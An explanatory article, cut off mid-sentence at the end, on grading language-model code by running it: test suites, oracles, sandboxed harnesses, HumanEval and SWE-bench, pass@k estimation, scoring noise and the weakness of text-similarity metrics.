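# Running generated code to score language-model answers: how it works, how often it errs and what it cannot test

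## What does it mean to grade an answer by running it?

Execution-based scoring means grading a language model's answer by running the code in it and checking what the code does. The model receives a task and writes a program, usually in Python. A second program runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. The answer passes or fails without anyone having to read it. Researchers use the method mostly to measure how well models write software, though some also turn questions from other fields into coding tasks so they can be scored this way.

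### One question, two answers

Suppose the question is how to find the median of a list of numbers. A model could answer in prose: put the numbers in order and take the one in the middle, or, if the list has an even length, the average of the two in the middle. It could also answer with a short Python function:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
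        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

To grade the prose, a marker has to read it and know what a median is. That is easy enough here, but the marker soon has to use judgement. If an answer leaves out lists of even length, two sensible markers could disagree about whether it is wrong, incomplete or just brief, without either making a mistake.

To grade the function, a grader can ignore the wording and call it:

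```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The word `assert` tells Python to stop with an error unless what follows is true. If both lines run without an error, the function passes. A function that always takes a single middle number fails, because it returns 3 on the second list instead of 2.5. The grader therefore doesn't have to judge whether leaving out the even-length case matters.

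Grading this way still requires judgement, now from whoever picks the lists. A function that doesn't sort still gets the right median for `[1, 2, 3]`, so a grader who tried only that list would have passed it. The function above crashes on an empty list, and the question didn't specify what should happen in that case. Somebody has to decide whether the crash counts as a failure, preferably before any answers come in.

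Other ways of grading work from the text of an answer. A person can read it and give it a mark. A computer can check whether it exactly matches a stored answer, which works well for a multiple-choice letter or a number but badly for a program, since renaming one variable breaks the match. Text-similarity scores are less strict. BLEU, which was devised for machine translation, gives credit for short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that no score based on matching can cope with the enormous number of differently written programs that do the same job. The newest option is the model judge, a language model that reads an answer and grades it, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A model judge can handle prose and costs much less than a person, but it does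 not run the code.

### The parts, and what Python does with them

Each `assert` line above is a test, a small program that calls the answer's code on a chosen input and checks the result. A set of tests is a test suite. The harness is the software that pulls the code out of the model's answer, runs it with the tests and records the verdict. Nobody has vetted the code, and it might delete files or try to reach the network, so the harness should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't harm the host machine.

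The expected outputs, 2 and 2.5 in the median example, also have to come from somewhere. Software testers call whatever determines the right output the oracle. In the median example, the oracle is a pair of stored values. It can also be a reference solution, a program already accepted as correct, which the harness runs on the same input to compare the outputs. For tasks with many right answers, it can be a checking program. If the task is to find any route through a maze, the checker can follow the route and see whether it hits a wall. For formal mathematics, the oracle can be a proof checker. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input the "test oracle problem". They point out that without an automatic oracle, a human has to judge whether the behaviour is correct.

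Python checks much less than newcomers tend to assume. It runs a file in two steps, although the user sees only one. Python first compiles the source into bytecode, which the Python documentation's *Glossary* describes as the program's internal representation. A virtual machine (software that behaves like a simple processor) then carries out the bytecode instructions. A missing colon causes a syntax error during the first step, so none of the file runs.

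Compiling a program shows little more than that its grammar is correct. *Errors and Exceptions*, in the Python documentation, gives the example of `4 + spam*3`, where `spam` is undefined. The expression compiles, and Python raises an error only when it tries to evaluate it. Errors that occur during execution are called exceptions, and a faulty line can raise one only if execution reaches it. A function that returns the wrong median raises no exception either, so only the tests check whether the program is correct. Some programs never finish, so a harness normally sets a time limit.

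A personal project by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini shows the whole process on a very small scale. Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, turned real conversations with chatbots into nearly 100 tests and graded most of them by running the code. The simplest fits on one line:

```python
"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")
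```

The sign `>>` means "and then do". The harness sends the request to the model, runs the Python code the model returns, and checks whether the output contains "hello world". Models often add conversational text around their code, so Carlini's fuller tests include a step that extracts the first block of code from the reply. The code runs inside a Docker container, a common kind of lightweight sandbox.

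Even this small test involves a debatable decision. A program that prints "Hello, World!" does what most programmers would expect, but because of the comma, its output does not contain the string "hello world". A longer version of the request avoids this problem by specifying the exact string to print. It also asks the model to explain in a sentence how the program works, but the harness extracts the code and discards the explanation, so the verdict would have been the same if the explanation had been nonsense.

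Another of Carlini's tests is to write a C program that draws an American flag as an image file. The harness compiles and runs the program, passes the picture to a model that accepts images, asks it which flag the picture shows, and searches the reply for "United States" or "USA". Running code can thus be combined quite easily with using a model as a judge.

### From punched cards to benchmarks

Grading programs by running them is much older than language models. In October 1960 Jack Hollingsworth of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute published a paper on an automatic grader for programming classes, which ran on an IBM 650. *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021), a programming teacher's blog post, describes how it worked. The grader loaded a student's compiled program from punched cards, set up the input data, ran the program and compared the output with an expected value. If the two differed,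 it stopped and punched a card indicating the error. It already had a harness, a test and an oracle. Hollingsworth justified it largely on economic grounds, since grading this way took about an eighth of the computer time that students needed when each ran their own program, and probably less than a third of the staff time.

Programming contests adopted the same method. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces contest-style judging systems to Stanford in 1961, after Hollingsworth's classroom grader. Texas A&M University organised the first International Collegiate Programming Contest in 1970, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils, followed in 1989. The software that marks such contests, called an "online judge" since 2001, compiles each submission and runs it on prepared inputs in the same environment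 for everyone. It checks that the program finishes without errors, stays within time and memory limits, and produces acceptable output. The collegiate contest marks each solution as correct or incorrect, while the Olympiad gives partial credit.

Programming courses also still use this method. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that most of the tools grade correctness, typically by running tests, and that few assess whether the code is readable, maintainable or documented. Teachers often hide some or all of the tests until the deadline, because a student who can see the expected outputs can write a program that just returns them. This kind of grading mostly doesn't work for open-ended projects, where students choose what to build, because nobody can write the tests without knowing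 what the program will do.

In 2021 three groups of researchers applied this method to language models at scale. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, drew most directly on programming contests. They collected 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, with more than 130,000 test cases, and based their evaluation on how people judge human programmers. Chen and colleagues, at OpenAI, wrote 164 problems by hand for a benchmark called HumanEval. They avoided existing problems because their models had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to contest problems are easy to find. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data is called contamination. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. At Google, Austin, Odena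 and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, built MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) from 974 small tasks that paid workers had written.

HumanEval is no longer a useful measure of leading models because its short, self-contained functions are too easy for them. Most later coding benchmarks still use variations of its format, which consists of a written task, a hidden suite of tests and a score that counts passes.

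### Three senses of "objective"

Hendrycks and colleagues described their benchmark as an "objective measure" of progress and its tests as a "gold-standard metric". People often describe execution-based scoring this way, and they are partly right. But "objective" can mean at least three things here, and the method meets some of these senses better than others.

Grading an answer by running it can mean that nobody exercises discretion at the moment of marking. Once someone has fixed the tests and the harness, the verdict follows almost automatically, and a grader who dislikes the code's style or feels generous cannot change it. Human markers can disagree widely. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had 28 students at their university, most of them new to grading, mark beginners' Java programs against a shared rubric, with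 four people marking each program. One submission opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. For correctness alone, it received a D, a C-, a B+ and an A+. The two harsher graders had marked down the stray window, while the two lenient ones had given more weight to the optional tasks the student attempted. A test suite would have given one answer, but only because its author had decided beforehand whether a stray window should lose marks.

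"Objective" can also mean that marking the same answer again gives the same verdict. The same study tested this by repeating a program from the first batch in the second. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice the repeat, only one gave it the same grades both times, and the correctness grade shifted by an average of 1.79 steps on a scale of fourteen letter grades. Graders also agreed poorly with each other. The groups averaged 0.2 for correctness on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, around 0 is no better than chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Alpha probably understates their agreement, because most of the programs earned high grades and the statistic runs low when one part of the scale dominates. A second statistic that corrects for this was 0.63, still below the threshold. More experienced markers with proper training might do better.

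Grading by execution is far more repeatable, though not perfectly so. A program that uses random numbers, or that finishes just inside the time limit, can pass on one run and fail on the next, and a different version of a software library can change the result. This is a good part of why online judges run every submission under identical conditions. Even then, only the verdict on a particular program is repeatable, and a model given the same task again may well write a different program.

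The third meaning is that the score measures the right thing, which running the code does not guarantee. For each task in MBPP, for example, a worker wrote a short description, a reference solution and three tests. When Austin and colleagues reviewed the results, they found that some tasks were vague or ambiguous, such as one that asked for a function to count the squares in a rectangle. Other tasks had tests that expected behaviour nobody would guess from the description, such as silently turning a decimal into a whole number. They repaired or dropped the flawed tasks. On 100 problems that appear in both the original and the repaired set, the model's score rose from 63% to 79%.

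The two figures differ by 16 points because people had rewritten the questions and the checks, not because the model had improved. Both came from running code against tests, with no discretion in the marking, so anyone repeating either measurement should get close to the same number. On the original set, the model failed some questions because it had to guess what their writers intended, rather than because it couldn't program. Scores can also be too high. Wasik and colleagues cite contest problems on which generally incorrect algorithms still earn very good scores.

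What a test should measure also depends on who is using it. Carlini's personal benchmark measures whether a model can help with the jobs Carlini brings to it, so it makes no difference whether the model worked out an answer or memorised it from someone else's identical question. Carlini says the benchmark is not a good measure of general ability. For a researcher who wants to know whether a model can solve problems it has never seen, a memorised answer spoils the measurement, because the harness records the same pass either way.

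## How do runs of a program become a score?

A benchmark score such as 80% summarizes hundreds or thousands of separate runs, each of one program against one test suite. The harness that Chen and colleagues released with HumanEval is a good example of how a single run works, because it is short and does little besides the essential steps. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, also adapted the code for its own grading tool.

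### From prompt to verdict

Each HumanEval problem is an unfinished Python function. The prompt gives the function's name, its arguments and a docstring, which is the description that programmers put in quotation marks at the top of a function. Here is an invented problem in the same format:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    """Return the sum of the decimal digits of n,
    a whole number that is zero or more.
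    >>> digit_sum(345)
    12
    """
```

Codex works by continuing the text it is given, and it tended to run past the end of the function and start writing others. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped it at the first new line that began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign. With chat models, the harness has to extract the code from the reply instead, as Carlini's does. If it extracts the wrong block, such as an example of how to call the function, a correct answer fails.

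In the copy of the code that Hugging Face hosts, the harness next joins four pieces of text into one program. They are the prompt, the model's continuation, the tests, and a last line that calls the tests on the new function. For `digit_sum`, the last two pieces might be:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(0) == 0
    assert candidate(42) == 6
    assert candidate(345) == 12

check(digit_sum)
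```

Python's built-in `exec` function compiles the combined text and runs it. If the program finishes without an exception, the harness records "passed". If time runs out first, it records "timed out". For any other exception, it records "failed", followed by the error message. The program runs in a separate process, so a crash does not stop the harness. In the adapted version on Hugging Face, the harness kills the process if it is still running a second after the time limit.

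Chen and colleagues used gVisor as their sandbox, which emulates the host's resources for each container. They thought an ordinary Docker container was too weak because it can share resources with the host, which might let a malicious program escape. Firewall rules blocked nearly all network connections. All Hands AI's *evaluation.mint.utils*, the documentation for another such harness, describes a lighter "reliability guard" that disables various destructive functions. This guard helps against accidents but does not replace a sandbox. In the public harness, OpenAI commented out the line that executes the model's code so that nobody could run it without first seeing the safety warning.

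None of this takes long. OpenAI's example run grades 32,800 programs, 200 for each of the 164 problems, in about 16 minutes.

### Five answers to one problem

Suppose five samples from a model continue the `digit_sum` prompt in these ways:

```python
# A
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(n)

# B
    return sum(str(n))

# C
    return n % 10 + n // 10

# D
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        total += n % 10
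    return total

# E
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(n))
```

Answer A lacks a closing bracket, so Python cannot compile the combined text and none of it runs, including the tests. The harness records a failure with a syntax error.

Answer B compiles but raises an exception on the first test. It turns the number into text and then tries to add up the characters, but Python can't add the character "0" to the number 0. The harness records a failure with the exception's message.

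Answer C adds the last digit to the number formed by the digits before it. This works for 0 and 42, but for 345 it adds 5 to 34 and returns 39. The answer's code raises no exception, but the third `assert` fails and stops the program. Because that `assert` has no message, the record contains only "failed".

Answer D handles 0 correctly, because the loop never starts. On 42 it adds the last digit over and over without removing it from `n`. The program would run forever, so the harness stops it at the time limit and records "timed out".

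Answer E passes all three tests.

A to D all score zero, even though a programmer would fix A in seconds, while C rests on a real misunderstanding of the problem. With only the first two assertions, C would have passed, although it is wrong for every number above 99.

### When there is no single right output

Comparing with `==` is fine for whole numbers and text. It goes wrong with decimals:

```python
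>>> 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3
False
```

Computers store most decimal fractions as nearby binary ones, and the small errors add up differently depending on the order of the calculation. Two correct programs can therefore disagree in the last few digits, so test writers accept any result within a tolerance. Python's `math.isclose(0.1 + 0.2, 0.3)` returns True because by default it allows a relative difference of one part in a billion. A relative tolerance allows no error when the right answer is zero, so a test may need an absolute tolerance as well.

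Choosing the tolerance takes some knowledge of the problem. A program that simulates a pendulum in small time steps may be accurate to only three or four digits, so a tolerance of one part in a billion would reject every reasonable answer. A tolerance of 1% would accept those answers, but the question may have been meant to test whether the program accounts for air resistance. If air resistance changes the result by only half a percent, a program that leaves it out would also be accepted.

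Other tasks have several answers that differ completely. Suppose the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. For the list `[1, 4, 6, 9]` and the target 10, both 1 and 9 and 4 and 6 are right, and a test with one stored pair would reject the other. A checking program tests the property that the task asked for:

```python
def check(candidate):
    nums, target = [1, 4, 6, 9], 10
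    a, b = candidate(nums, target)
    assert a in nums and b in nums
    assert a + b == target
```

This accepts either pair in either order. But the checker is a program too, and it has a bug. If somebody adds a 5 to the list, it will accept 5 and 5, even though the list contains only one 5. Checkers get harder to write when the task asks for the best answer rather than any valid one. To confirm that no shorter route through a maze exists, for example, the checker needs the shortest length, which usually comes from a reference solution.

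### Scoring a change to an existing project

HumanEval uses problems and tests written for the benchmark. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes both from real software. On GitHub, where programmers share code, an issue is a bug report or a request for a feature, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. *SWE-bench* started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept as candidates the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.

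SWE-bench then ran the relevant tests twice for each candidate task, once before the developers' fix and once after it. The fix, usually called the gold patch, serves as the reference solution. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it check whether a change resolves the issue, and SWE-bench labels them FAIL_TO_PASS. Tests that pass both times check whether a change breaks something that used to work, and SWE-bench labels them PASS_TO_PASS. Every task needed at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test. After this filter and checks that the software installed and ran, 2,294 tasks remained. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

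The model gets the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix. It never sees the new tests. It produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove, and the harness then works through these steps:

1. Reset the project to its state before the fix.
2. Switch to the software environment for that version of the project and install it.
3. Add the developers' new tests.
4. Apply the model's patch. If that fails, try to repair the patch's formatting and apply it again.
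5. Run the tests and read the result of each one from the log.

The task counts as resolved only if all FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests pass. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. Step 4 mattered a lot in 2023, when models struggled with the patch format. Claude 2, the best of the first models tested, resolved about 2% of tasks. It produced a patch that applied on 43% of them, so more than half of its attempts scored zero before any test ran.

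Each project prints its results differently, so Jimenez and colleagues had to write a separate parser to read each project's log. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds such tasks automatically in four languages, instead uses the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes, normally zero for success. The verdicts from exit codes matched manual inspection in every case.

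Tests can also fail before the fix for the wrong reason. If the developers' fix introduced a function called `parse_header`, and the new tests call it by that name, the tests cannot start on the old code. A model that solves the problem with a function called `read_header` will fail them, even though the issue didn't specify a name. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose first run showed errors of this type. *SWE-Factory* calls this pattern "error2pass", and its case study concluded that such tasks make models look worse than they are.

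The format has since spread beyond Python bug fixes. The 2026 survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* lists versions for Java and other languages, issues with images, adding features, and longer jobs (SWE-bench Pro, for example). Tests borrowed from real projects also cause problems, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

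The same approach works for tasks that don't produce a patch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model that books flights. The model may finish by saying it has made the booking, but the grader checks the database for a reservation.

### All the tests or a share of them

SWE-bench gives a patch that fixes the issue but breaks one old feature the same zero as no patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) also counts partial fixes, patches that break old behaviour and missing patches as failures. Jimenez and colleagues call a patch "breaking resolved" if it fixes the issue but damages something else, and "partially resolved" if it passes only some of the FAIL_TO_PASS tests and harms nothing. Both outcomes were fairly rare in their experiments. Most patches that applied but scored zero passed none of the FAIL_TO_PASS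 tests, and 60% to 70% of those changed no test result.

An alternative is to give credit for the share of tests passed. This choice can change a score a lot. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write 58 complete software projects from written specifications. Coding agents are models that can run commands, look at the results and carry on working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 43 projects that built successfully. Those 43 passed 91.0% of their tests on average, but only 13 of the 58 projects (22.4%) passed every test. Counting the 15 projects that didn't build as zeros would lower the average to about 67%. Someone could therefore accurately describe the same work as 91%, 67% or 22% successful, depending on how they scored it.

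Which of two systems ranks higher can also depend on the score used. The same experiment tested ChatDev, a framework in which several copies of a model play different roles in a software team. With Claude Sonnet, ChatDev passed 89.3% of tests on the projects that built, while Codex, OpenAI's current agent of that name, passed 88.5%. But 12 of Codex's projects passed everything, compared with 10 of ChatDev's. Both differences are too small to mean much.

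Partial credit is most useful when models solve almost no problems, because the share of tests passed can still distinguish two weak models. Hendrycks and colleagues reported this share alongside the strict score on APPS because, according to Chen and colleagues, the strict scores were so low that they were noisy.

The share of tests passed can mislead because tests are not equal portions of a job. In a SWE-bench task with one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, the median number of each, a patch that does nothing passes 51 of the 52 tests, or 98%. Similarly, a function that is supposed to recognise prime numbers but always answers "no" will pass most of its tests if most of the inputs aren't prime. The strict rule therefore seems the better default for a headline score, with the share of tests passed as a supplement for people who want to know how the failures came about. But the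 strict rule gets harsher as a suite grows, because every extra test is another chance to fail, so strict scores from suites of very different sizes are hard to compare.

### Why the same program can get a different verdict

The verdict on a program can depend on the environment it runs in. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, accepted `np.int` as a name for whole numbers until version 1.24. An answer that uses the name passes with an older version installed and raises an exception with a newer one. A program that writes to the folder `/tmp` will usually work on Linux and fail on Windows. Jimenez and colleagues dealt with this by manually building a separate environment for each release of each project.

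Some tests, called flaky tests, give different results even in a fixed environment, usually because they depend on random numbers, the clock, the network, or the order in which tests run. When Chen and colleagues collected extra problems for training, they ran their checks several times and removed the problems whose results changed. A harness can also run the reference solution first. If a program known to be correct fails, the environment or the test is at fault. Yang and colleagues did this for all 2,590 of their tasks before grading any model.

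Environments can still stop working over time. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers checked by hand. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a methods page from a research group that runs its own evaluations, reports that 16 of the 500 do not run reliably on its machines, typically because a test needs the network or a library is no longer compatible. Epoch excludes those tasks. Similarly, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Excluding tasks usually has little effect on the score. For one model that Epoch checked, the score without the 16 tasks would have been 59.8% instead of 59.9%. Scores on the same tasks rose by much more in February 2026, when Epoch changed the tools around the model, the environments and the limits on how much text a model could process.

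Time limits stop programs like answer D, but they also reject correct programs that are slow. On the hardest APPS problems, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per problem and, with a three-second limit, found a fully passing program for 3.2% of the problems. The figure rose to 5.9% when they also counted programs that ran out of time on some test but gave no wrong output. Programming contests reject slow programs deliberately, because finding an efficient method is part of the problem. In other settings, the limit may just reflect how long someone was willing to wait. OpenAI also warns that some correct programs may fail HumanEval if the machine running the harness is short of memory.

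The environment affects an agent's run from the start, because the model works inside it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the size of this effect. Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out from a command line, and its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task came with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but immediately killed any container that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it temporarily.

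Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six different resource allowances, from the strict one up to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate hardly changed up to three times the recommendation, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. From there to no limit, it rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The total gain from the strict setting to no limit was 6 points.

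With the extra resources, the agent could now solve tasks that it couldn't solve before. In one task, it has to produce a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some language models start by installing Python's standard data-science libraries, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Which models look more capable therefore depends on the memory limit, which most leaderboard readers never see. Tight and generous limits are both reasonable, but they test different things.

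The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models other than its own. It noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this formally. It advises being sceptical of leads below 3 percentage points unless the two configurations are known and match.

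Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results, including a time limit of eight hours per task. They also changed the version numbering to show how an update affects old scores. A change in the first number means users must run the models again, a change in the second means they only need to regrade the old answers, and a change in the third means the old scores remain valid.

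Errors in the tasks can affect scores more than any of this. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in the instructions, tests and environments of 28 of the 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. At least in this case, the benchmark ranked agents much better than it measured the share of tasks they could do.

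### Several attempts at the same task

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce one program that passes and another that fails. If p is the chance that a single answer to a task passes, the chance that k answers all fail is (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p, so it has to come from samples. The crudest way is to draw k answers for each task and note whether any of them passed, but that gives one yes or no per task and a noisy result. Chen and colleagues drew more answers than they needed, 200 per task, and counted how many passed. With n answers of which c pass, one can ask what would have happened with only k of them. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n, where C(n, k) is the number of combinations. In C(n − c, k) of these, all the chosen answers come from the failures.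 The rest contain at least one pass. This gives the standard formula:

**pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

If a task has ten answers, two of which pass, and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers from the ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Estimating p as 2/10 and putting that into the first formula gives a score that is too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, which is lower than the result from the formula with combinations. That would be the correct pass@5 if p were exactly 0.2, but getting two passes out of ten is a matter of luck. Suppose p really is 0.2 and somebody repeats the whole experiment many times. Sometimes none of the ten answers will pass and sometimes four will. Over all these repetitions, the first formula gives an average of 0.59, while the formula with combinations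 gives the correct average of 0.67.

The formula is unbiased because any particular group of k answers has a (1 − p)^k chance of failing completely, and the formula averages over all the groups of k in the sample. The shortcut in effect puts each answer back after drawing it, so it can draw the same failure several times. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut's estimate was still too low when the number of samples was more than five times k. Since the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, a laboratory that used the shortcut could raise its score just by drawing more samples. With fewer than k samples, there is no unbiased estimate, and OpenAI's harness omits pass@k.

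Pass@5 has to be calculated for each task before averaging over tasks, because it cannot be worked out from the average pass@1. Two models can both have an average pass@1 of 50% on the same two tasks but differ in pass@5. A model that always solves one task and never the other has a pass@5 of 50%, while a model with an even chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@5 of 97%.

The score depends heavily on k. In the older results that made the measure well known, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues also used different temperatures for different values of k. For one of their smaller models, 0.2 worked best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more varied, which helps when only one answer out of a hundred has to be right.

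A pass@100 of 70% means that at least one of a hundred generated programs passes the hidden tests on 70% of the problems. The benchmark uses those tests to find the working program, but a user without tests has to choose another way and may pick a program that fails. Chen and colleagues tried picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (tokens are the pieces of words that models produce). This achieved only a small part of the gain that choosing with the tests did. With a version of Codex further trained on complete functions, one random sample solved 37.7% of the problems, this method solved 44.5%, and choosing with the tests solved 77.5%.

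Even a few tests help a great deal. APPS problems include sample inputs and outputs in their descriptions. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one answer each. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 answers per problem and kept only those that passed three of these examples, a single answer from the remainder solved 22.8%. Developers whose project already has a good test suite can filter answers in a similar way, so pass@k with a large k may be a reasonable guide for them, but it is a poor one for somebody who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it without testing it.

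### Passing every time

People who rely on a program often care whether the model succeeds on every attempt. If c of n answers pass, the share of groups of k answers that contain only passes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which researchers write as pass^k.

The two measures can differ widely. If eight out of ten answers pass, any group of five includes at least three passes, so pass@5 is 1. But the chance that all five pass is only 22%, because 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no failures.

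In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran every SWE-bench Verified task ten times for each setup. DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the same figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

These numbers also show that some tasks were much harder for DeepSWE-preview than others. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together, so the model must have been nearly certain to solve some tasks and nearly certain to fail others, while its results on the rest depended on luck.

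### How much a few points mean

Most published scores for agents come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such scores vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. They ran each setup ten times, using three models, two sets of tools around each model and two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

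Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. In theory the model then always takes the most probable next token and should repeat itself exactly, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause small differences. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 on the same task were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a certain piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code more generally. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

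Averaging over several runs reduces this kind of noise, but small differences take many runs to detect. With the typical variation Bjarnason and colleagues found, it takes about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a real 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

The choice of tasks is a second source of error, and repeating the runs does not reduce it. HumanEval's 164 problems are a small sample of those it could have included, and a different 164 would have given a somewhat different score. If one treats the problems as a random sample, the standard error of a score p on N tasks is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a score of 80% on 164 tasks, the standard error is 3.1 points and the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. For the same score, the margin is about 3.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and more than 8 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

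These margins apply to a single model's score. When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task can detect smaller differences, because both face the same easy and hard problems. Yang and colleagues compared systems this way, using a test that counts only the tasks where one system succeeded and the other failed. On 150 tasks that each required a complete file, 88.0% of the files from Codex built successfully, against 70.7% when the same underlying model wrote the file without exploring the project, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

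Most gaps on leaderboards are much smaller. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the published results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where each agent attempts each task at least five times. The analysis accounted for the fact that five attempts at one task give less information about an agent than single attempts at five tasks. It found that 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to tell apart. The agents in places 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

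## Does running code judge correctness better than comparing text or asking a reader?

Running a model's answers takes a test suite, a sandbox and a working environment for every task. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) called the method costly, slow and insecure. Most of that work would be unnecessary if a text-comparison formula, or a model or person reading the code, could reach the same verdicts. Text comparison clearly can't, but the case against readers is weaker, and model judges in particular have improved a lot since 2024.

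### Comparing the text

Here are three functions that are supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```python
# A
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

# B
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x < best:
            best = x
    return best

# C
def largest(values):
    return sorted(values)[-1]
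```

A and B differ by one character, but B returns the smallest number instead of the largest. C shares almost no wording with A but returns the same result. A and C pass the test `largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3`, and B fails it. If A is the reference solution, a text-similarity score will be higher for B than for C.

BLEU calculates the share of the answer's runs of one, two, three and four words or symbols that also occur in the reference, with a separate share for each length. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. Changing one symbol stops one run of length one and at most four runs of length four from matching. A program of 100 words and symbols that differs from the reference by one symbol therefore scores about 0.97.

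Dong and colleagues give a similar example with bubble sort, a simple way of sorting a list. A copy of the reference with `=` where it needed `>` did not compile, but its BLEU score was 0.961. A working version with other variable names and an early exit scored 0.204. CodeBLEU, a variant for code, gives extra weight to the language's keywords and also compares the programs' grammatical structure and the flow of data between variables. It scored them 0.884 and 0.265, respectively.

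The best-known evidence of this in real model output is from 2021, when Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for all the HumanEval answers they had sampled from the largest Codex model. They plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers for four randomly chosen problems, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Wrong programs often scored higher than right ones, so no cut-off would have separated them.

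Later scores try to compare meaning rather than wording. CodeBERTScore uses a language model to turn each token of a program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for tokens with similar uses, and then matches each token in the answer with the closest one in the reference. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, checked it on ten models' answers to HumanEval and MBPP. Its correlation with passing the tests was 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is weak, even though a correlation with a yes-or-no result usually can't reach 1.

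Some of Naik's averages for MBPP show how this affects a comparison of models:
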